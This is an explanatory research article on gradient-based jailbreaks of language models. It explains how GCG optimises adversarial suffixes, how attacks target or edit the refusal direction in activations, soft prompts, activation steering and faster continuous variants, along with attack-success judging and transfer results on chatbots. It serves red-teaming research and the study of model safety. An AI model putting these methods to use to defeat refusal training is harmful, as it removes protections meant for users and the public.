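# Gradient-based attacks on language models: targeting internal representations versus targeting outputs

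## What is the difference between attacking a model's internals and attacking its outputs?

Gradient-based attacks on language models use a model's own derivatives to find changes that will make it misbehave. The usual aim is a jailbreak, an input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG optimises an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker adds after a request.

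Researchers have since built attacks around a model's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output. Some attacks search for text that shifts those vectors in a chosen way, while others change the vectors directly as the model runs. People tend to call both "attacks on internals" and contrast them with attacks on outputs. The contrast is real, but "attacks on internals" can mean several things, and whether GCG counts as one depends on which meaning is intended.

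### From request to reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a forged doctor's note, and the developer wants the chatbot to decline. The software puts the request into a template, between the developer's instructions and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zou and colleagues point out that the user controls only the request. A program called a tokeniser then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary.

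The model begins by looking up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, write the computation compactly:

$$h_0 = \mathrm{Emb}(y_{<t}), \qquad h_l = T_l(h_{l-1}) + h_{l-1}, \qquad o = \mathrm{FFN}(h_L)$$

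Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far, $T_l$ for the transformation at layer $l$, $L$ for the number of layers, FFN for a final output layer, and $o$ for the output log probabilities. The $h_l$ are the activations, which many papers call hidden states or internal representations. Each token position has one activation vector at every layer, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 vectors. Each vector typically holds between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026, *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport*).

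The plus sign in the middle equation means that each layer adds its result to the vector it received. Information therefore passes through the model as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Someone who controls the computation can add or subtract another vector, and the later layers will work from the altered sum.

The model turns its final activation at the last position into a probability for every possible next token given the $n$ tokens before it, usually written $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In many settings it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Early tokens strongly affect the rest of the reply because every later token depends on them. The model will probably refuse after opening with an apology and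 comply after opening with "Sure, here is".

Refusal comes from a late stage of training. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names the two common techniques: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer, and direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Both techniques shift the model's weights so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The same weights that could produce the doctor's note also produce the refusal. Developers may also put filters around a model, but those are separate programs.

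That shift leaves a trace in the activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same over harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r^{(l)} = \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) recount in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* that erasing the component of the activations along a vector known as the refusal direction made open chat models stop refusing. Most attacks on activations use this vector or something like it.

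### Gradients, access and transfer

An attack that searches needs a number to push down, called the loss. GCG's loss is the negative log probability of a target opening $x^{\star}$, an affirmative phrase that restates the request:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens in the target. If the model gives that opening a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. At one in two it is about 0.7.

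A gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss would change with a small change in one quantity the attacker might vary. In training, developers use gradients to adjust the weights while holding the text fixed. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this idea to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to fool classifiers. The method suits images because a pixel can get slightly darker, but it doesn't suit text because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

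Zou and colleagues work around this by writing each token as a "one-hot" vector, a row of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is a rough estimate of how swapping in that token would change the loss. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist swaps, then tests a sample of them by running the model. Computing the gradient means working backwards from the output through every layer to the input, so even an attack aimed only at the model's reply uses the model's internals to guide its search.

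Computing such a gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights, activations and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies. NIST's general definition of "white-box" also requires knowledge of the training data, and NIST classifies an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". Jailbreak papers rarely follow this definition and usually call a model with downloadable weights a white box, whether or not its training data are public.

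An attacker who cannot read the target model's weights can sometimes develop an attack on another model and then use it on the target. If the attack works on the target model, researchers say it transfers. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and then tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not read.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

Papers report an attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attempts that count as successful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, spell out its common form. For $n$ requests $q_i$, each with up to $K$ replies $y_{it}$, a request counts as broken if any of its replies satisfies the judge $J$:

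$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t\le K : J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

Both subscripts can change the result a lot. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 90 tries give a chance of $1-0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, even though the attack is no better. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, an open chat model from Meta, without any attack. The measured success rate was 100% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and 50% with a stricter judge.

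The judge that needs the least compute is the list of refusal phrases, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of them. This rule is fast and reproducible, but Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) note in *Soft Prompt Threats* that it passes nonsense that lacks the phrases and fails harmful answers that include an apology. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared the rule with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. It agreed with the experts 80% of the time but passed 23% of the replies they had rejected.

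A second option is a classifier, a model that labels replies. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to decide whether a reply exhibits a described harmful behaviour. Other researchers prompt a general-purpose language model to judge replies by written criteria. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, for example, a refusal scores zero and any other reply earns points for being specific and convincing.

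Human annotators remain the reference standard, but they also need a definition of "harmful". In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), annotators rated replies from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful, even when the instructions would have failed in practice. Annotators scoring for useful detail, as StrongREJECT does, might well have rated some of those replies lower.

Figures from Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge matters. Attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data scored 96.0% when judged by refusal phrases, 62.7% by a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% by a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. When the researchers read the final replies from Vicuna, another open model, 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English. GCG on Llama 2 scored 34%, 4% and 18% under the same three judges. The judges have no consistent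 order from lenient to strict, since the classifier gave an attack built on nested fiction 0% and the language model gave it 37.3%.

Studies disagree on how far to trust the better automatic judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them on 400 human-labelled replies and found that the best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels, found that judges performed close to chance. Part of the gap arises because annotators in the larger study saw only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes nearly all the easy refusals. Mu's test also somewhat favoured JADES, because the 400 replies came from the work that introduced it. Still, a lead of a few points for one attack over another means little unless the same judge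 scored both and both had the same number of tries.

An attack that suppresses the refusal direction acts on whatever produces refusal phrases, so a judge that looks only for those phrases may count the attack as a success even when the reply is useless. This problem is especially acute for Xing and colleagues' attack, which also blocks refusal phrases while the model writes its first few tokens. They used a separate judge to decide whether the attack had succeeded, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies as failures.

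### Reading, aiming and changing

"An attack on the model's internals" can mean that the attacker reads the model's internals, measures the loss on them, or changes them directly. An attack can do any one of these without the others, so it helps to ask about each separately. NIST already distinguishes an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capabilities, and Xing and colleagues distinguish methods that use internal representations to guide the search from methods that intervene on them.

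| Attack | What the attacker reads | Where the loss is measured | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box rewriting (PAIR) | Replies only | On the reply, by a judge's score | The wording of the prompt |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | On the probability of an affirmative opening | Tokens in a suffix |
| Activation-guided text attack | Weights, gradients and activations | On the activations, for instance along the refusal direction | Tokens in a suffix |
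| Soft prompt | Weights and gradients | On the probability of an affirmative reply | Input vectors that need not match any token |
| Activation steering | Activations | Usually no loss; the vector comes from averaged activations | Activations while the model runs |

PAIR, a method from Chao and colleagues, uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the exchange, and the attacking model revises its prompt based on the reply and the score. It often succeeds within twenty queries. In the same paper, GCG's budget was about 256,000 queries per request, though those queries were candidate suffixes tested on a model the attacker was running.

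Chao and colleagues distinguish prompt-level jailbreaks, which are meaningful text and often work like social engineering, from token-level jailbreaks, which come from a search over individual tokens and often read as gibberish. This distinction is about the text and the unit of search, so it does not match the one between attacking outputs and attacking internals. For example, LatentBreak, a method that Xing and colleagues list among their comparisons, keeps prompts readable but uses feedback from the model's activations to choose word substitutions that preserve the prompt's meaning.

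GCG is an output-level attack, if that term means an attack whose goal is measured on the reply or on the probabilities of its words, whatever access the attacker has. GCG tries to make certain words more likely, and it does so by changing only the text of the prompt. It is the one entry in the table that is easy to mistake for an attack on internals, because it needs white-box access and uses gradients that have passed through every layer. But the attacker needs the weights only to find the string, which anyone can then paste into a chat window.

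Attacks on a model's internals and attacks on its outputs differ in what the search optimizes for and in what the attacker must have access to. Both kinds change the internals, and researchers score both by what the model finally writes. A suffix can change the reply only by first changing the activations, and an edit to the activations helps the attacker only if it changes the reply.

The activation-guided text attack isolates the first of these. Cakar and colleagues kept GCG's token search and replaced its loss. The simplest of their versions takes the activation $h$ at one layer $\ell$ and one position $p$, measures how far it extends along the refusal direction $d$, and squares the result:

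$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left(\frac{h_p^{(\ell)}(x)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}\right)^2$$

The formula contains no target reply. The search favours suffixes that make the request look less like something to refuse along this one direction, without specifying the wording of the answer. Directional-GCG, from *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), does much the same using the angle between the activation and the refusal direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searches for a suffix that reproduces the effect of adding a vector to the activations. All three methods target activations but still produce a text suffix.

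Cakar and colleagues argue for their loss by saying that GCG targets a symptom of refusal, the output probabilities, while their loss targets the mechanism. This argument relies on a hypothesis about how the model refuses. If the refusal direction captures only part of what makes a model refuse, a search can reduce this loss to zero and the model can still refuse.

A soft prompt leaves text behind. Schwinn and colleagues append free vectors $e_{adv}$ to the embeddings of the request, $e$, and adjust them all at once by gradient steps:

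$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}\left(F(e\,\Vert\, e_{adv}^{t}),\,y\right)\right)$$

Here $F$ is the model, $y$ the affirmative reply the attacker wants, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Vert$ means that one sequence follows the other. The search is much easier than GCG's because the attacker can adjust the vectors continuously. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any tokens, so the attacker can't type them as a prompt and has to control the software that feeds the model its input. A soft prompt has the goal of an output-level attack, but its method is an activation edit, a direct change to embeddings or activations while the model runs.

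Activation steering is the other familiar activation edit. In the form that *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes, the operator adds a fixed vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the activation at a chosen layer:

$$h^{(l)\prime} = h^{(l)} + \lambda\, r^{(l)}$$

Steering with the refusal direction as $r$ and a positive $\lambda$ makes a model refuse more, which is the purpose in *AlphaSteer*. An attacker reverses the sign to make it refuse less. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) explains that the vector usually comes from pairs of texts, one that shows a trait and one that doesn't. The procedure may therefore involve no search and no gradient. Steering can also weaken a model's safety when the person steering it doesn't intend to. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a model towards "self-awareness" gave an attack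 success rate of 42%. Across six models, the damage to safety correlated with how much a steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction.

An attacker can also edit activations while optimizing an objective on the output. Xing and colleagues blend the activations of a harmful request with those of a harmless request of similar structure, at selected layers and positions. They choose the proportions using a loss on the output that makes a compliant continuation more likely and stock refusals less likely. Their attack therefore intervenes deeper in the model than Cakar and colleagues' does, but it targets the output, as GCG does.

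### Two uses of "representation-level"

Researchers use the term "representation-level" for different things, so it doesn't reliably identify attacks that target a model's internals. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, call their Doublespeak attack a "representation-level jailbreak", but the attacker changes only words. A few example sentences use an innocent word where a harmful one belongs, and the request then uses the innocent word too. Making the prompt requires no gradients, no loss and no access to the model's weights. When the researchers examined open models afterwards, they saw the innocent word's activations drift towards the harmful meaning in the later layers. They chose the label because they think this drift explains why the attack works.

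Nanfack and colleagues use "representation-level" for attacks that manipulate activations. Their method estimates the distributions of activations for harmful and harmless requests. It then computes a map $T(x) = Ax + b$ that carries the first distribution onto the second with as little movement as possible, a technique known as optimal transport, and applies the map inside the running model. They contrast representation-level attacks with prompt-level attacks, among which they include adversarial suffixes. Chao and colleagues reserve "prompt-level" for readable text and would call the same suffixes token-level. Nanfack and colleagues also count the soft prompts of Schwinn and colleagues as representation-level, although those have an output objective.

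So one label covers both an attack that anyone can type into a chat window and one that requires control of the machine running the model. An activation-guided text attack fits neither usage well, because it changes only text, as Doublespeak does, but needs white-box access to find that text. Doublespeak is not itself activation-guided, because it does not use activation measurements to choose its words.

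## How does GCG find an adversarial suffix?

GCG starts with a placeholder suffix and changes one token at a time, looking for changes that make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. Choosing a change is hard because every position has tens of thousands of possible replacements, and measuring the true effect of each one requires running the model with it in place.

### Why text is hard to optimise

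Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. Gradients give limited help in searching them, because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. Swapping a token replaces its embedding with another that may be far from that point.

Optimising a soft prompt gets around this because its vectors can change smoothly, but replacing each vector with the nearest real token afterwards badly damages the prompt, as Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. An experiment by Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, helps explain why. They trained soft prompts to make GPT-2 perform five text-classification tasks, with a penalty that pulled each prompt towards the embeddings of irrelevant text, such as the instructions for a different task. The penalty reduced the prompts'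 accuracy by between 0.6% and 2.3% on average, depending on the task. Yet on four of the five tasks, the tokens nearest to the trained vectors matched the irrelevant text almost word for word. Many different vectors share the same nearest token, and they can have very different effects on the model.

By mid-2023, automatic searches for adversarial text had a poor record against chat models, which could have meant that the models were robust or that the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested existing attacks on problems known to have a solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a rare token, then ran the attacks on the same problems. ARCA, which swaps tokens, solved 11.1% of them, and GBDA, which relaxes tokens into probabilities, solved 3.1%. Even with ten times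 as many tokens to adjust, the attacks solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The researchers conjectured that a better search could make aligned models misbehave using text alone. GCG appeared the following month, with Carlini and Nasr among its authors.

### The loss

The probability of the target opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so GCG's loss, the negative log of that probability, is a sum with one term for each of the $H$ target tokens:

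$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n},\,x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right)$$

Each term takes the earlier target tokens as given, so the attacker can place the whole target after the prompt and get every term from one forward pass, without generating any text. Carlini and colleagues had already targeted the opening of a reply for this reason, since scoring a complete reply would have required generating it token by token and propagating gradients back through every pass. They also found that a model that began with harmful text usually continued with it.

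Zou and colleagues give two further reasons for not targeting a full answer. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker writes may be unlikely for that model. A full answer also fits only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that worked for many.

A target can also be too short. If it were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that changes the subject, because a model will readily output "Sure" in response to a request for a joke. Zou and colleagues therefore have the target repeat the request. For the forged doctor's note, it would be "Sure, here is a forged doctor's note".

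Some terms in the sum are harder to reduce than others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, tracked the loss at several target positions during GCG runs and found that most of the difficulty came from the first token. This would make sense if the first token mostly determines whether the model refuses or complies, since "here is" follows easily after "Sure". They argue that adding up all the terms obscures the most important one, so their version first searches for a suffix that produces the first token, then adds the rest of the target.

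The loss also ignores everything after the reply's opening. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that begin with the target and then refuse or continue with something harmless. It adds a penalty for refusals that follow the target and, once the target appears, another for harmless continuations.

### One iteration

Each iteration begins with a forward pass and a backward pass on the current suffix. A token's embedding is its one-hot vector multiplied by the model's table of embeddings, so the slope for putting token $v$ at position $i$ follows from the chain rule:

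$$g_{i,v} = \nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot e_v$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding now at position $i$ and $e_v$ is the embedding of the possible replacement. If the current token is $u$, the estimated effect of the swap is

$$\mathcal{L}(u\rightarrow v) - \mathcal{L}(u) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$$

The term $g_{i,u}$ is the same for every replacement at that position, so GCG can rank replacements by $g_{i,v}$ alone. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, one backward pass gives 640,000 estimates.

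At each position, GCG shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative values. In the 2023 experiments $k$ was 256, which left 5,120 possible swaps across the suffix. GCG then samples 512 of these swaps, each time picking a random position and then a random token from that position's shortlist, so a token ranked 200th is as likely to be picked as one ranked first.

Each sampled swap produces a candidate suffix that differs from the current one in a single token. GCG runs the model on all 512 candidates, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The published algorithm doesn't compare this candidate with the suffix it replaces, so if every sampled swap raises the loss, GCG still accepts the one that raises it least.

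Zou and colleagues ran this loop for 500 steps, which accounts for GCG's 256,000 queries. The forward and backward passes that produce the gradients add only another 1,000. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, report 2.57 million passes for the same procedure, but this looks ten times too high because they also say their own method takes 93% as much computation as GCG, and its 240,000 passes are 93% of about 257,000.

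### A toy example

Imagine a model whose vocabulary has only five words, each with a single number as its embedding: moss (0), lamp (1), river (2), fold (3) and gate (−1). The suffix has two words, and its loss depends on their numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(a+3b-5)^2}{5}$$

The starting suffix is "moss moss", so the loss is 5 and the target opening has a probability of about 0.7%. The slope of the loss is −2 for the first word's number and −6 for the second's. Multiplying these slopes by the words' numbers gives the estimates below.

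| Position | New word | Estimated change in loss | Exact change | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | lamp | −2 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| First | river | −4 | −3.2 | 1.8 |
| First | fold | −6 | −4.2 | 0.8 |
| First | gate | +2 | +2.2 | 7.2 |
| Second | lamp | −6 | −4.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | river | −12 | −4.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | fold | −18 | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| Second | gate | +6 | +7.8 | 12.8 |

Putting "fold" in the second position ranks first by a wide margin. The estimate has the loss falling from 5 to −13, which is impossible because a negative log probability can't be below zero. The estimate extends the slope at "moss" in a straight line, but the real loss stops falling when $a+3b$ reaches 5, and "fold" takes that sum to 9.

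Suppose GCG shortlists two words for each position. It would choose "fold" and "river" for both, which makes four candidate swaps. If the random sample includes all four, GCG computes their exact losses, which are 0.8, 1.8, 3.2 and 0.2. It then makes the swap with the lowest loss, putting "river" in the second position, and the target's probability rises to 82%. The swap with the best estimate has the highest exact loss, 3.2, and would have raised the probability to only 4%.

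The next iteration starts from "moss river", where $a+3b$ is 6. The slopes are now positive, so the words with the lowest numbers rank highest. The previous step's ranking would now favor the wrong words, so GCG computes a new gradient after every swap.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The error in the toy example comes from the length of the jump, but in a real model the direction matters too, because each embedding has thousands of dimensions. Xu and colleagues show that a token can rank highly just because its embedding is far from the current one, even if it lies well away from the direction of steepest descent. They therefore shortlist tokens by direction first, then consider the size of the step. *GlitchMiner* (2024) similarly argues that a linear estimate is most accurate for nearby points, and that GCG and AutoPrompt make up for its errors by testing large batches.

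In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how noisy GCG's gradient ranking is. They used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, rather than to jailbreak it. They generated new candidate swaps at each stage of earlier runs and recorded the gradient rank of every swap that helped. Within GCG's shortlist, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. They also drew candidates from the model's own predictions of likely text and found many useful swaps that the gradient had ranked near the bottom, most of them punctuation and formatting tokens.

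The loss in these experiments came from a single internal feature, so jailbreak losses may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that the gradient is useful mainly for discarding most of the vocabulary and does little to rank the remaining tokens. GCG's sampling fits this well because it ignores rank within the shortlist. But the random draws make runs inconsistent. When Cardoso and colleagues started several runs from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known for that feature.

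Because GCG uses an exact check to choose among candidates, an attacker can also use a less accurate gradient that takes less compute. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. A bad prediction can waste candidates, but GCG still evaluates each one it tests exactly.

### From HotFlip to GCG

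Most of GCG's parts come from earlier work. The method for estimating swaps comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which changed individual characters to fool programs that sort news stories by topic. Testing every possible change would have required a forward pass for each character at each position, so HotFlip used one backward pass to estimate the effect of every change and chose the one with the best estimate. It then combined changes using a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts as candidates. In the toy example, a greedy version of HotFlip would choose "fold" for the second position without testing the swap, which actually helps little.

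Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added the exact check in *AutoPrompt*. To study what language models had learned in training, they searched for "trigger" tokens that helped a model fill in a blank correctly, for instance with a word showing whether a film review was positive. AutoPrompt takes one trigger position at a time, shortlists the $k$ tokens with the best estimates, and runs the model on each. It computes its estimates by multiplying the gradient by each token's embedding, which by the chain rule gives the same numbers as GCG's one-hot gradient.

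GCG draws candidate swaps from every position and keeps the one with the lowest exact loss, whereas AutoPrompt chooses a position before it tests any swaps. If AutoPrompt picked the first position in the toy example, its best swap would be "fold", with a loss of 0.8. GCG can also test "river" in the second position, which gives a loss of 0.2.

Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change raised the share of harmful strings that Vicuna 7B reproduced exactly from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG. Both methods used the same shortlist size and the same number of candidates per step. A likely reason for the improvement is that some positions have no good swap at a given step. AutoPrompt wastes the whole step if it picks one of these positions, while GCG wastes only the candidates it drew there.

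### One suffix for many requests and models

The procedure so far produces a suffix for one request on one model. To find a universal suffix, one that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues attach the same suffix $p$ to several requests $x^{(j)}$, each with its own target opening and loss $\mathcal{L}_j$. GCG then builds the shortlist for suffix position $i$ from the summed gradients:

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{m_c}\nabla_{e_{p_i}}\mathcal{L}_j\left(x^{(j)}\,\Vert\, p\right)\right)$$

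where $m_c$ is the number of requests in use. GCG limits the length of each gradient before adding it, which stops a single request from dominating the shortlist. It keeps the candidate with the lowest total loss, so a swap that helps with one request can still lose if it does enough damage on the others.

The search begins with a single request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using every request from the start. They trained the suffix on 25 requests, then tested it on others not used in the search.

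GCG can add models in the same way, by summing their losses. One run used the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and another also included two sizes of Guanaco, a related open model. This is simple when the models share a tokeniser, because the entries in their gradients then correspond to the same tokens. It fails for soft prompts if the models' embeddings have different sizes, because a vector made for one model doesn't fit the other.

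A universal suffix takes much more compute to find. With 25 requests and two models, each candidate needs 50 forward passes, so a step with 512 candidates needs 25,600. The attacker runs this search once and can then reuse the suffix.

### Replacing the search with a continuous one

At each step, GCG tests several hundred single-token swaps and keeps only the best one. A continuous method can adjust the whole suffix at every step, but the final suffix must consist of real tokens. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with two continuous methods.

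One of them was PEZ, which Wen and colleagues built mainly to find text prompts for image generators. PEZ maintains a soft prompt. At each step it finds the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the soft prompt. Small updates build up until a different token becomes the nearest. Because the model runs only on real tokens during the search, converting the soft prompt to text at the end doesn't suddenly change the model's input.

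The other was GBDA, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). GBDA gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. This is possible because the model receives a weighted mixture of embeddings instead of discrete tokens. At the end, GBDA samples ordinary text from the probabilities and checks which samples work. It was effective against the text classifiers it was designed for, but neither GBDA nor PEZ produced an exact match when Zou and colleagues tested whether they could make chat models output specific harmful strings.

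According to Hu and colleagues, the search tends to settle on dense mixtures in which many tokens have some weight, and keeping only the heaviest token changes the input so much that the loss jumps. Cakar and colleagues call this drop in performance the "projection gap".

Both groups try to close the gap during the search instead of at the end. Hu and colleagues make the mixtures sparser as the attack improves. After each update, they keep only the $S$ largest weights at each position, where $S$ is $e$ raised to the number of target tokens the model still predicts wrongly. $S$ is therefore about 20 when three predictions are wrong and falls to 1, a single token, when all are correct. Hu and colleagues report better results than GCG in half the running time.

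Cakar and colleagues' method, Soft-GCG, uses the same kind of relaxation as GBDA but controls it with a falling temperature. It keeps a vector of adjustable scores $\phi_i$ for each suffix position, with one score per token, and turns the scores into weights:

$$\tilde{s}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\phi_i + \epsilon_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad e(\tilde{s}_i) = \sum_{v}[\tilde{s}_i]_v\,E_v$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is random noise that helps the search avoid getting stuck, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The model runs on the blended embeddings, and the gradient updates the scores at all positions at once. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, with no batch of candidates to test.

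Lowering the temperature shifts the blend's weight onto a single token at each position. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, then without noise their weights at a temperature of 2 are 62% and 38%, so both affect the model. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. By the end of the search, the blend is close to real text, so picking the highest-scoring token at each position should change very little.

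Cakar and colleagues expected to need some ordinary GCG steps at the end to repair the damage from this conversion. They tried several ways of dividing the steps between the two methods and found that the GCG steps were unnecessary. On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, which they report as a 33-fold speedup. In shorter runs of 500 steps, it was about 43 times faster.

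The evidence that Soft-GCG saves time is stronger than the evidence that it succeeds more often. In their long runs, Cakar and colleagues generated only one suffix per configuration, a small sample for methods that depend on random draws, and they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The advantage may also shrink on other models. Soft-GCG needs a score for every token at every position, and Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. The attack failed completely on Gemma 3 12B, though Cakar and colleagues could not separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of better safety training.

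## What did Zou et al. establish, and how much of it holds now?

In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that an automated search, GCG, could jailbreak chat models, that one suffix could work on many requests, and that suffixes made on open models sometimes worked on commercial chatbots. Later studies confirm that automated search works on open models, although stricter judges give lower success rates. Universal suffixes exist, but GCG doesn't reliably find them on models with strong safety training. The transfer claim has held up worst. On the newest commercial models with published results, suffixes from an unrelated open model fail more than 90% of the time.

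### AdvBench and the white-box results

Earlier benchmarks for attacks on language models mostly covered narrow tasks, such as fooling a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test for harmful output. It has two lists of 500 items each. The harmful strings are texts such as threats and insults, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text. The harmful behaviours are instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow one. A person sometimes has to judge this. An uncensored version of Vicuna generated both lists after being shown handwritten examples, five at a time.

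The strings are the harder test, because they average 16 tokens and one wrong token counts as a failure. The 20 optimised tokens made up the whole user message for the strings and followed the request for the behaviours. The table compares GCG with AutoPrompt, its closest predecessor. Each method ran a separate search for each of 100 items in the first two rows, and optimised a single universal suffix on 25 requests in the last two.

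| Test | Vicuna 7B, GCG | Vicuna 7B, AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B, GCG | Llama 2 7B, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact harmful string | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| Harmful behaviour, separate suffix for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Universal suffix on its 25 training requests | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| Universal suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

The continuous methods PEZ and GBDA never scored above 11% on any of these tests.

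GCG's lead over AutoPrompt depends on how hard the model is to break. On Vicuna, both methods found a universal suffix that worked on 98% of new requests, and GCG was clearly better only at making the model output exact target strings. On Llama 2, which had much stronger safety training, AutoPrompt's universal suffix worked on about a third of new requests and GCG's on 84%.

Oddly, GCG's universal suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of requests not used in the search, while suffixes optimised for a single request worked only 56% of the time. Extra compute may explain some of the gap, since the universal run tested each candidate on as many as 25 requests. It may also help that a suffix that has to produce 25 different target openings can't rely on the wording of any one of them. The 84% comes from a single suffix, so it shows that a universal suffix exists for Llama 2, but not how often GCG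 would find one.

These experiments showed that a suffix can change what a model writes. None of them measured activations, so they don't show what the suffix changes inside the model or establish an attack on representations.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues tested transfer with three universal suffixes and a fourth made by joining those three. Two of the three came from separate runs on Vicuna, and the other came from the run on both Vicuna and Guanaco. They tried the suffixes on 388 AdvBench behaviours that they had not used in the search.

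| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, plus an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
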